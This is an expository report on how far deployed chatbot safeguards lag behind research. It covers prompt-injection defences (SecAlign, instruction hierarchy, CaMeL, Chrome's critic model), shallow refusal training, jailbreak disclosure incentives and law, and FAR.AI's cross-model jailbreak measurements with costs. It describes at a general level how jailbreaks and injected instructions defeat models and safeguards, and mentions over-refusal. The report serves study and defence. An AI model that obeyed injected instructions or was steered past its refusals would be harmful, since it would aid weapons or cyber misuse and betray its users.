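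Here Δ₁ is how much the log-probability of the wanted answer has changed since training began, and Δ₂ is the same for the unwanted answer. β sets how strongly the difference between them counts, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both changes are zero, so the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the model comes to favour the wanted answer. StruQ trained the model only on good answers, whereas SecAlign also shows it answers to avoid. The SecAlign paper does not present the method as a complete solution to prompt injection.

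SecAlign seemed to have almost no side effects until its developers tested it on larger models and harder tasks. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that SecAlign cut the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training had always placed the injected instruction at the end of the text, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's own request, so the assistant did nothing.

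The team therefore put about half of the injected instructions at the beginning. It also trained the model on its own answers instead of an older model's, so that training changed its style less. The table shows the results on fixed attacks, with two commercial models for comparison. InjecAgent, like AgentDojo, tests assistants that use tools, while SEP tests ordinary text tasks.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | Llama 3.3 70B with Meta SecAlign | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
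|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 92.8% |
| AgentDojo injections that succeed | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| InjecAgent injections that succeed | 53.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| SEP injections that succeed | 99.7% | 4.0% | 52.6% | 74.6% |

The rise in completed tasks is probably peculiar to this version of Llama. The team could not fully explain it, and two other models' completion rates on AgentDojo fell by about two percentage points after the same training. The commercial models resist injections well when they use tools but poorly in ordinary text tasks. Their developers may have concentrated on tools because an injection can do more damage there. The comparison is rough because GPT-5 and Gemini may have other defences around the model.

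Fixed attacks also make Meta SecAlign look stronger than it is. Adaptive attacks nearly always defeated it in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. In the team's own test with attacks computed from the model's internals, 47.1% succeeded, compared with 53.8% against SecAlign.

Meta employed some of this defence's authors, including Sizhe Chen, who was also at Berkeley, and supported the research through a joint programme with the university. The finished models are licensed for commercial use, so a company can build a product on them without negotiating with the inventors. OpenAI and Google have their own models, so they would have to repeat the training. None of this is evidence that Meta uses the defence in Meta AI.

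OpenAI has hired people who built, broke and measured defences like Meta SecAlign. Chuan Guo, who shared the main technical work on Meta SecAlign while at Meta, is now the first author of *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on the same problem. His co-authors include Milad Nasr, who helped to break StruQ and Meta SecAlign, and Sam Toyer, the first author of Tensor Trust, a collection of attacks that OpenAI used in 2024 to test its instruction hierarchy.

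Their paper and Meta SecAlign both try to stop the model from learning shortcuts. Guo may have brought that concern to OpenAI, but the resemblance is weak evidence that he did, because OpenAI had already worried in 2024 that a model might learn to refuse too much.

OpenAI's current hierarchy has four levels. The company's own rules come first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's, and text from tools. Guo and colleagues define it with sets. Let *B*₀ contain every possible response, and let *C*ᵢ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*. Starting from the top, the model computes

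*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Suppose a developer tells a maths tutor never to give away an answer. If a pupil asks for hints in Spanish, a response can satisfy both him and the developer, so the tutor gives hints in Spanish. If he asks for the answer in Spanish, no response can satisfy both. Applying the formula to his whole message would discard the request for Spanish as well. The model therefore has to split a message into separate instructions before it ranks them, which is one reason the behaviour is hard to train.

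Guo and colleagues wrote simple training tasks that a short program can mark, such as following a rule to include a certain word in every reply. During training, a second model writes lower-ranked messages meant to make the first break the rule, and revises them based on whether they worked. Some tasks contain allowed requests that look forbidden, so a model that refuses everything suspicious loses marks.

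When OpenAI tried this on GPT-5 Mini, the model's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against people who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so nearly 12% of those attempts still worked. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports the results for general ability under the heading "No capability regressions", but the trained model's win rate in ordinary chat against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The paper calls these regressions slight, but they might matter more to a company with hundreds of millions of customers.

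OpenAI describes the trained version as an internal model and does not say that it has replaced GPT-5 Mini. It does say it trains its models in general to follow the hierarchy. It has also published the training tasks, so the student could use them to train an open model.

### Limiting what an agent can do

A model trained to resist hidden instructions may still occasionally obey one, so some researchers design the surrounding software to reduce the harm when it does.

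In the dual-model pattern, one model plans the work and can use tools but never reads outside text. The other reads the outside text and has no tools. Suppose a user asks her assistant to send a photo of a leaking pipe to the address in a plumber's latest email. The planning model writes the steps: open the email, have the reading model extract the address, and send the photo there. It passes the address along without reading it. An instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step, such as forwarding the whole inbox, but it can still make the reading model extract the wrong address, and the photo would then go to a stranger.

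CaMeL, which Google DeepMind developed with ETH Zurich in 2025, deals with this remaining problem by tracking where each piece of data came from. The planning model writes its steps as a short program in a restricted form of Python. Separate software runs the program, labels every value with its origin and checks the labels against a policy before each tool use. The policy might let the assistant send photos to anyone in the user's contacts, but require the user's approval if the address came from an email.

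*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) assesses the design for business use and compares it with an ordinary sandbox, which limits the kinds of action a program can take. If a sandbox allows email at all, an injected instruction can still send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can permit the plumber's email and stop the stranger's. The assessment also finds CaMeL's use of Python to be a weakness, because features of the language make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

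CaMeL should stop attacks like the student's email attack, which sends a user's private messages to a stranger, if someone has written a suitable policy. Writing one is harder for a general assistant than for a program with a single job, because people ask assistants to send many kinds of things to many different recipients. If the policy requires approval too often, users may start approving requests without reading them.

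In December 2025, Google explained how it protects the agent in Chrome, which can click, type and shop for a user. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, that checks each action the main model proposes and vetoes those that do not serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page's unfiltered content, so hidden text on the page cannot reach it directly. After a veto, the main model makes a new plan, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, writes that the design is "inspired partially by the dual-LLM pattern as well as CaMeL research".

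In Chrome, however, the planning model reads web pages, which the dual-model pattern and CaMeL both try to avoid. A shopping agent has to see the page to know what to click. Google kept the idea that the component with the final say should not read untrusted text. But the critic is a language model and can misjudge an action, whereas CaMeL's software applies fixed rules. If a fake review leads the agent to choose a more expensive T-shirt, the critic may still approve adding it to the basket, because the action appears to match what the user wanted.

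The critic also resembles the user-instruction classifier, the most successful defence that Chongyang Shi and colleagues had tested on Gemini. Shi, who led those tests, also co-wrote CaMeL. Google might therefore have built something like the critic without CaMeL, but Parker's acknowledgement is still clearer evidence of influence than anything OpenAI has published about StruQ.

Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for each task. In the full design, a separate check sorts relevant sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. An agent buying ingredients for a recipe could read the recipe site and fill a basket at the supermarket's site, but a hidden instruction could not send it to the user's bank. The agent can pass information from the permitted sites only to sites where it may act. This restriction is similar to CaMeL's control over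 data, but Parker traces it to Chrome's long-standing rules for keeping websites apart. Google first shipped a simpler version that tracks only the sites where the agent may both read and act.

Some of Chrome's other protections do not rely on a model's judgement. The agent has to ask the user before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites. If the model writes a web address itself, the browser allows it only if it is a known public address, because an invented one could carry private data to an attacker. Google pays up to $20,000 for reports that demonstrate a breach of the new boundaries.

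According to Parker, Google also uses techniques like Spotlighting, although an adaptive attack usually got past it in the company's own tests. Google had reason to use it anyway, because marking text takes very few resources and did not make Gemini worse at ordinary tasks, and in Chrome the critic and the site limits still offer protection if it fails. A weak defence can therefore reach a product more easily than a strong one if it needs few resources and does not annoy users.

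### Refusals beyond the first few words

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* (O'Regan, 2025) reports on work at Princeton University that explains many jailbreaks by this process. During safety training, a model learns to answer harmful requests with an apology and a refusal. Once it has written the first few words of a refusal, it continues to refuse, so the training changes little in the rest of the answer. If an attack gets the model to begin by agreeing, the model tends to go on to give the harmful help.

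The researchers call this shallow safety alignment. They also found that it underlies an attack some of them had identified in 2023, in which a customer weakens a model's refusals by training it further on their own data. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at a leading machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, in April 2025.

One proposed defence is to train the model to recover from a bad start. The training data would include answers that begin to comply with a harmful request and then break off with a refusal. Even if the model didn't stop reliably, this training would help with long answers. A model with a 10% chance of stopping at each sentence, independently of the others, would finish a 20-sentence harmful answer only about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). If the dangerous part were in the first two sentences, the model would finish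 it 81% of the time.

Recovery training was effective against several attacks, but it has a drawback, since tighter constraints can reduce a model's abilities. Constraining only the first few tokens leaves the model free to be useful in the rest of its answer. Prateek Mittal, who led the work with Peter Henderson, considers deeper training necessary but not sufficient.

OpenAI has two known links to this research. Its Superalignment Fast Grants were one of several sources of funding, and the paper's lead author, Xiangyu Qi, now works on AI safety at OpenAI. Neither link shows that ChatGPT uses the method. OpenAI could have funded the work to learn about the weakness, and Qi may work on something else.

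An outsider could not easily settle the matter by testing ChatGPT. If an answer starts to comply and then stops, the model may have recovered, or a separate monitor or classifier may have cut it off. A company that uses a monitor or classifier gets some of the benefit of deeper refusal training without retraining its main model. The Princeton method has an advantage for open models, because people who download these models can run them without the developer's classifiers.

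### Data from the companies

Companies can also help outside researchers build better tests. Transluce, a non-profit in San Francisco that studies the behaviour of AI systems, examined how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns of use, without the conversations, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users talk more like real ones. Google also worked with Transluce, but Axios does not report that Google sent similar data.

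Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were having suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and measured dozens of models on 14 kinds of behaviour. Recent models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most helped too readily with writing and other tasks related to suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A model might recommend professional support and supply harmful material in the same response. A test that only checked for a helpline number would have marked that response as safe.

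This partly provides the realistic tests that Haohan Wang asked for, but Transluce depended on the companies to choose and summarise the patterns. If a company's scan missed a kind of conversation, the simulated users would probably miss it too, and nobody outside the company could check without reading the chats.

The companies have not said what they changed as a result. Google told Axios that Gemini continued to improve, OpenAI that it had more work underway, and Anthropic that such reports showed where its safeguards could be better. Transluce plans to publish its testing tools by the end of 2026. The companies could then run them on each new model before release, and outsiders could check whether the weaknesses remain.

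Anthropic gave other researchers more control in a pilot in spring 2026. Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, designed their own studies of how people use Claude. They ran the studies through Anthropic Insights, a tool that finds patterns across many conversations while protecting users' privacy. Stanford and Oxford each studied about 250,000 Claude chatbot conversations, and METR a similar number from Claude Code. Anthropic paid for the analysis, and its legal and privacy teams reviewed each study's final set-up.

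The pilot studied how people use Claude and did not test defences, but samples of this size would solve one of the student's problems. At a false refusal rate of 0.05%, about 125 of 250,000 harmless conversations would be wrongly blocked, give or take about 22, which is easily enough to tell her classifier from one with twice that rate. Anthropic's staff or another model could judge which of the blocked messages were harmless, so she would not need to read them.

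Such a sample could still miss the people her classifier would affect most. Anthropic left business and API accounts out of the pilot, and many professional biologists and security engineers probably use Claude through them.

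## What each side gains and risks

The doctoral student has a few years to turn research on a weapons jailbreak, an email attack and a classifier into a degree. OpenAI and Google need to run their products and keep their customers. Both sides gain from safer chatbots, but each gets little reward for the long work of turning a research finding into a safeguard.

### What academics earn credit for

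A student can write a paper about an attack more easily than one about a defence. She can prove that an attack works by carrying it out, and her result stands even if the company blocks the attack the next day. To prove that a defence works, she has to show that it will stop unknown attackers, and another team can refute her with one successful attack. Nasr, Carlini and their colleagues gained a paper by breaking twelve published defences, and their results refuted the main claim of most of the papers that had proposed them.

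Researchers get even less credit for maintaining a defence. Google found that it had to retest every defence on each new version of Gemini. A paper on the student's classifier would be new, but reviewers would probably consider a second paper on retraining it for the next model routine. Some security conferences check that the software behind an accepted paper runs and award it a badge, but they don't reward her for maintaining the software after she graduates.

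Bounties also encourage doctoral students to look for flaws, because they rarely pay for defences. OpenAI's $50,000 bounty for a universal jailbreak in biology is more than most American doctoral students earn in a year. But a student who took part would have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which would probably keep the finding out of her thesis.

Even an ordinary embargo carries a risk for the researcher, because a rival may publish the same finding while she waits. Two teams independently found the flaw that exposed part of OpenAI's and Google's models in 2024. If the chance of a rival publishing is 10% a month, she has a 27% chance of losing priority during a three-month embargo (1 − 0.9³). A dated acknowledgement from the company would at least let her prove that she found the flaw first.

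Some academics do keep working on a defence for years. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner followed StruQ with SecAlign and then Meta SecAlign, repairing weaknesses of the earlier versions. Each version was new enough to publish, and Meta supported the last one. The student might find it easier to maintain her classifier if a company paid for the work.

### Money and access from the companies

In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million of Superalignment Fast Grants, its largest offer to outside safety researchers. Academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. OpenAI disbanded its own superalignment team five months later, so a researcher planning a long project could not assume the company would remain interested.

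OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered much less, up to $1,000 in API credits for each approved project. That is enough for some attacks, such as the one Nasr's team used to extract ChatGPT's training data for about $200, but not for a thorough test of a defence. The people who attacked Anthropic's 2026 classifiers made 198,000 attempts, which would cost $1,980 even at one cent each.

Anthropic also gives safety researchers free API credits and runs a fellowship. It offered its 2026 groups four months of full-time research with a mentor, a stipend of $3,850 a week, and about $15,000 a month for computing. The student could get a lot done on those terms, but she would have to interrupt her degree, and four months is too short to maintain a classifier through several generations of Claude.

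Google has made a smaller gift on looser terms. University of Washington's *UW Researchers Collaborate on AI Chatbot Safety* (2026) announced in December that Google had given $100,000 to a joint project with Carnegie Mellon University. Jevan Hutson, Emily Tseng and William Agnew will study how to make chatbots safer for people who use them for companionship and emotional support. They will examine the protections that lawmakers and companies are introducing, and the constitutional limits on what the law can require. The gift is unrestricted, which normally means the donor sets no conditions on how the researchers use it. It comes to about $33,000 for each of the three investigators, which will not pay for a large team.

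Researchers who depend on a company's money may soften their conclusions about it, especially if they hope for a second grant. A company can also influence research by choosing what to fund. If Google paid for ten studies of wellbeing and none of its policy on jailbreak reports, all ten could be honest and Google would still have avoided an awkward subject.

OpenAI's grants helped pay for Princeton research that found safety training often affects little more than the first few words of an answer. The researchers published this finding even though it was unwelcome for every company that relies on such training. But one case cannot show what other grant holders left out, or which projects nobody proposed because they seemed unlikely to win funding.

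Access to data can make researchers more dependent on a company than funding does. Google cannot take back a gift that universities have already spent, but a company can stop sharing its data at any time, and nobody else can supply it. Anthropic also reviewed the set-up of each study in its spring 2026 pilot. But without data sharing, researchers cannot test their classifiers on real Claude conversations.

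A researcher offered company access to test her classifier should probably accept it, as long as she can publish whatever she finds and disclose the terms. The case for accepting is weaker for a study comparing how quickly companies fix jailbreaks, because that study needs reports and repair dates more than private conversations, and an unfavourable result would embarrass the company helping her. Public funding would suit that study better.

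### What a fix is worth to a company

Companies fix flaws partly because misuse is already happening. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots for help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. A company could lose customers if its chatbot were linked to such a case.

Researchers who find a flaw can also create bad publicity. Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. Others publish what they find to get attention or force a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn companies against threatening researchers or breaking promises to them, citing an independent researcher who made six Microsoft vulnerabilities public.

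A safeguard's drawbacks are more certain than these benefits and appear sooner. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also started keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that this has "real costs" with customers. Many users complained that the safeguards blocked too much.

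The company bears the costs of a safeguard, while most of the harm from a jailbreak falls on other people. Suppose a better classifier would cost $3 million a year in computing and lost customers. It would prevent $10 million of fraud against strangers, but only $1 million of damage to the company's reputation. The public would gain from the classifier, but the company would lose $2 million by deploying it. Courts can change this calculation by making the company pay for some of the harm.

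### A report as evidence of negligence

To win a negligence case in the United States, a victim has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her harm. The judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

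*B* < *P* × *L*.

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose a fix would cost $2 million, and the jailbreak it blocks could contribute to an attack that causes $5 billion of damage. If the company puts the probability of this at one in 10,000, the expected loss is $500,000, and leaving the flaw unfixed looks reasonable. Then the student reports that the jailbreak is reliable and easy to find, and the company raises its estimate to one in 1,000. The expected loss is then $5 million, and the company ought to pay for the fix. If it does nothing and the attack happens, the victim's lawyer can use her report, and any company reply confirming it, to show what the company knew.

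In 2024, legal scholars quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned that fear of liability can deter a developer from documenting its models' risks, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Barton-Cooper and Gleave apply this reasoning to reports from outsiders and conclude that a company has a perverse incentive not to acknowledge a jailbreak report.

The argument is stronger for a company's own tests than for outside reports. A company that never runs a test has no result to hand over in court. But once the student has sent her email, she has a dated copy that a victim's lawyer can ask her for. The jury would learn that the company had a warning and ignored it. Many American states also allow punitive damages, on top of compensation, against a defendant who consciously disregarded a serious danger. A company cannot rely on ignorance either, because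 courts also consider what a careful company should have known.

A company that fixes a flaw promptly can use the fix as evidence of care. If it fixes the flaw only after someone has been hurt, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents the victim from using the fix to prove negligence. The rule does not generally exclude the original report or the company's analysis of it, so the company may still fear that those documents will be used against it.

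A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to accept reports and fix flaws but write down as little as possible. That would protect users from the reported jailbreak, but the student would not have the repair date and success rate she needs to decide what to publish.

A victim would also have to prove that the jailbreak made a difference. If other chatbots would have given the attacker the same help, the company could argue that the harm would have happened anyway. This makes the threat of a lawsuit weakest for flaws that several companies share.

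OpenAI has shown that it cares about liability. In April 2026 it testified in support of SB 3444, a state bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. Anthropic lobbied against the bill, and an Anthropic spokesperson called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". OpenAI backed away from the bill after a public backlash. None of this proves that any company has ignored a jailbreak report to avoid creating evidence. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI could equally have gone unanswered because nobody had time to read it.

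### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government can pressure a company much faster than a court can. After Amazon jailbroke Fable 5, export controls on the model reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. They also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, and applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. By that night, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

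On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Four days later it lifted the controls, which had lasted 18 days. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed the decision.

How Amazon's finding reached the government is less certain. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. It cites two people familiar with Amazon, who say that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government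 had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Unnamed sources in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) say that at least five other companies also called officials.

The two sides also disagree about what happened on 12 June and why. Several of the claims in the table come from unnamed people.

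| Question | Government side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic get a fair warning? | Officials spent hours asking it to act and used export controls as a last resort | A call at 1 pm gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, with no details of the threat |
| Did it refuse to act? | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5 | The finding was too narrow to justify withdrawing the model |
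| How serious was the jailbreak? | It unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities | It exposed simple vulnerabilities that other public models could also find |
| Had a Chinese-linked group used it? | The government suspected so, on evidence that remains unclear | The White House did not raise Chinese access with the company |

Anthropic has the better evidence on how serious the jailbreak was, because it named the weaker models that could do the same work. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. However, Anthropic showed her the report. Outsiders have only each side's word on whether Anthropic refused to act.

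Other disputes may have made the government quicker to act. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had reportedly lost trust in Anthropic when it widened access to an earlier Mythos model, including to a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of links with China. The White House adviser David Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. If these disputes did matter, the same jailbreak might have had much less effect on a company with better relations with Washington.

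The directive's legal basis was also doubtful. Export controls treat giving certain technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems and was on "very shaky legal ground".

Under this pressure, Anthropic built the new classifier, opened the public channel for cyber jailbreaks, and made promises to the government that go well beyond this flaw. It will give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and provide computing power for government research. Academics gained only the public channel, which is unpaid.

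Anthropic had commercial reasons to settle quickly. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that open hostility from the administration, or the risk that officials might switch off its models again, could have obstructed those plans. Its concessions are therefore poor evidence that it had come to think the jailbreak was dangerous.

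Pressure depended far more on who reported a jailbreak than on what the report contained. Amazon's jailbreak, which Anthropic judged minor, led to the withdrawal of a model that Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its chief executive can telephone the Treasury Secretary. Barton-Cooper, a student with no such money or access, reported a chemical-weapons jailbreak to xAI and got an automated reply.

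Such pressure may also make companies more secretive. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Companies might also become less open with outside researchers if they come to see each report as a possible reason for a shutdown. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a process set by law and based on technical facts.

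### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act and the newer state laws in California and New York cover testing, audits and serious incidents, but they do not give academics a general right to a reply when they write to a company.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them and reduce any "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to comply. The Code is voluntary, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes its safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

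Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. They can claim an exemption if a model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. After release, they must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for further testing.

The chapter protects these evaluators better than most company policies do. A company may not sue them or close their accounts over their tests or publications if they follow its disclosure policy, respect users' data and do not endanger the public. It may not normally delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, but it can do so in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

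This is a much better deal than a private bounty programme that demands indefinite silence. But the protection appears to cover only evaluators the company has accepted, so the student probably could not claim it for tests she ran from an ordinary account. Even if she qualified, the company could delay publication of a finding such as an unfixed weapons jailbreak. The Code suggests bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels as ways to monitor a model, but it does not require the company to answer every report.

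Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The student cannot make the Commission open a case, but she can send it her evidence. A company that might later have to explain how it handled her report has a good reason to deal with it, even if it has no duty to reply.

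California has focused on disclosure by companies. *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime* describes SB 53 as one of four AI bills that the state passed in less than a month. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A company can apparently meet the second requirement by disclosing that no outside evaluators were involved.

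SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The public can report incidents too, so the student could go to the state instead of waiting for the company. But the legal definition mostly covers cases where someone has suffered harm or a developer has lost control of a model, so a jailbreak she found in a laboratory and reported privately would probably not qualify. The law also protects certain employees who raise concerns about their own company, but this does not help her.

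California's SB 813, which the governor approved on 9 September 2026, deals with outside assessment more directly. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments of AI risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). According to a California State Assembly analysis written before the final vote, a state agency designates auditors for their expertise, and they can check whether a system complies with state law or assess it against an advanced safety standard. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

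SB 813 could give companies more scrutiny from people they have not chosen to train or employ, but it deals with formal audits. A university laboratory would need designation as an auditor before it could conduct one. The student's unsolicited email would not count as an audit, and the framework does not appear to require a company to answer it.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's. They owe this duty to the state, so a company can still choose not to reply to a student who emails it a jailbreak.

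## How far deployed safeguards lag behind published research

Three measurable gaps could show how today's chatbots compare with what researchers already know. A company may leave a jailbreak open long after someone has published or reported it. It may lack a defence that other companies already use. And at any given time, one company's chatbot may be much easier to jailbreak than another's.

Each gap requires different evidence. An outside researcher measuring how long jailbreaks stay open would need the date of each report, the date of the fix, and the share of attempts that succeeded before and after it. Companies rarely publish any of this. Finding unused defences would require a list of the defences each product runs and a test of the product with and without each one. Companies publish parts of that list but withhold the rest from attackers, and therefore from outside researchers too.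 Differences between companies are the easiest to measure from outside, because anyone with enough accounts can send the same attacks to every chatbot in the same week.

### Four models in one week

In the week of 13 July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI compared Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. More than 100 million combinations are possible, so they took a sample. The software picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500 by hand.

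The team had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Trying every combination on every request and model would have taken 2.16 million queries. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per field and kept it only if it worked on at least half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, using the same threshold, and then tested those that passed on all 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the requests in any one field.

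| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the tester's combinations worked on Grok. In cyber, Grok's weakest field, the cost fell to $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results. These prices cover only the API charges for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They exclude the effort of replacing accounts that a company closes, so a company with strict account monitoring may be harder to attack than its price suggests.

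This difference is hard to see without a jailbreak, because all four chatbots then refused nearly all the requests about chemistry and explosives. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in other models. When asked directly for harmful content, Claude Haiku 4.5 never gave it and Gemini 3 Flash gave it about 3% of the time, but models differed widely once testers used jailbreaks.

An AI grader marked FAR.AI's results. People who checked 600 of the answers found that it had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it missed successes at the same rate for every jailbreak, one that worked on 90% of requests would have scored only about 69% and been left out of the count. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The grader's mistakes are unlikely to explain the two zeros, because people who checked 200 answers from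 earlier Claude and GPT models found no successful jailbreaks.

Still, many jailbreaks could exist despite the zeros. When 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues also left out all attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and such attacks defeated most of the twelve academic defences tested in 2025. The developers whose unreleased models FAR.AI tests may also have trained their safeguards on its techniques. If Anthropic and OpenAI did so, their models had an advantage in this comparison that they would not have against an attacker using unfamiliar techniques.

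### The jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol

A month after FAR.AI's test, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave also helped prepare the FAR.AI report, which found no universal jailbreak.

The jailbreak probably predates FAR.AI's test. According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a summary of OpenAI's safety document for the model by the security vendor Penligent, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding a vulnerability and writing code to exploit it. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated these attacks before releasing the model. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave mean one of these jailbreaks, FAR.AI tested a version that OpenAI had already patched against it.

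The two findings are compatible anyway, because FAR.AI sent fixed combinations of known techniques, whereas the institute's specialists could study each refusal and try something else. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been good at stopping a cheap attack and much worse at stopping a skilled team. Stopping the cheap attack still matters, because a petty criminal with $58 poses a different threat from a government's hackers. But the public evidence does not show whether the institute's specialists could have broken the released version as quickly as they broke the earlier ones.

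OpenAI reports that its automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on one A100 chip. It planned to keep searching after release and to reproduce, mitigate and retest any jailbreaks that people reported.

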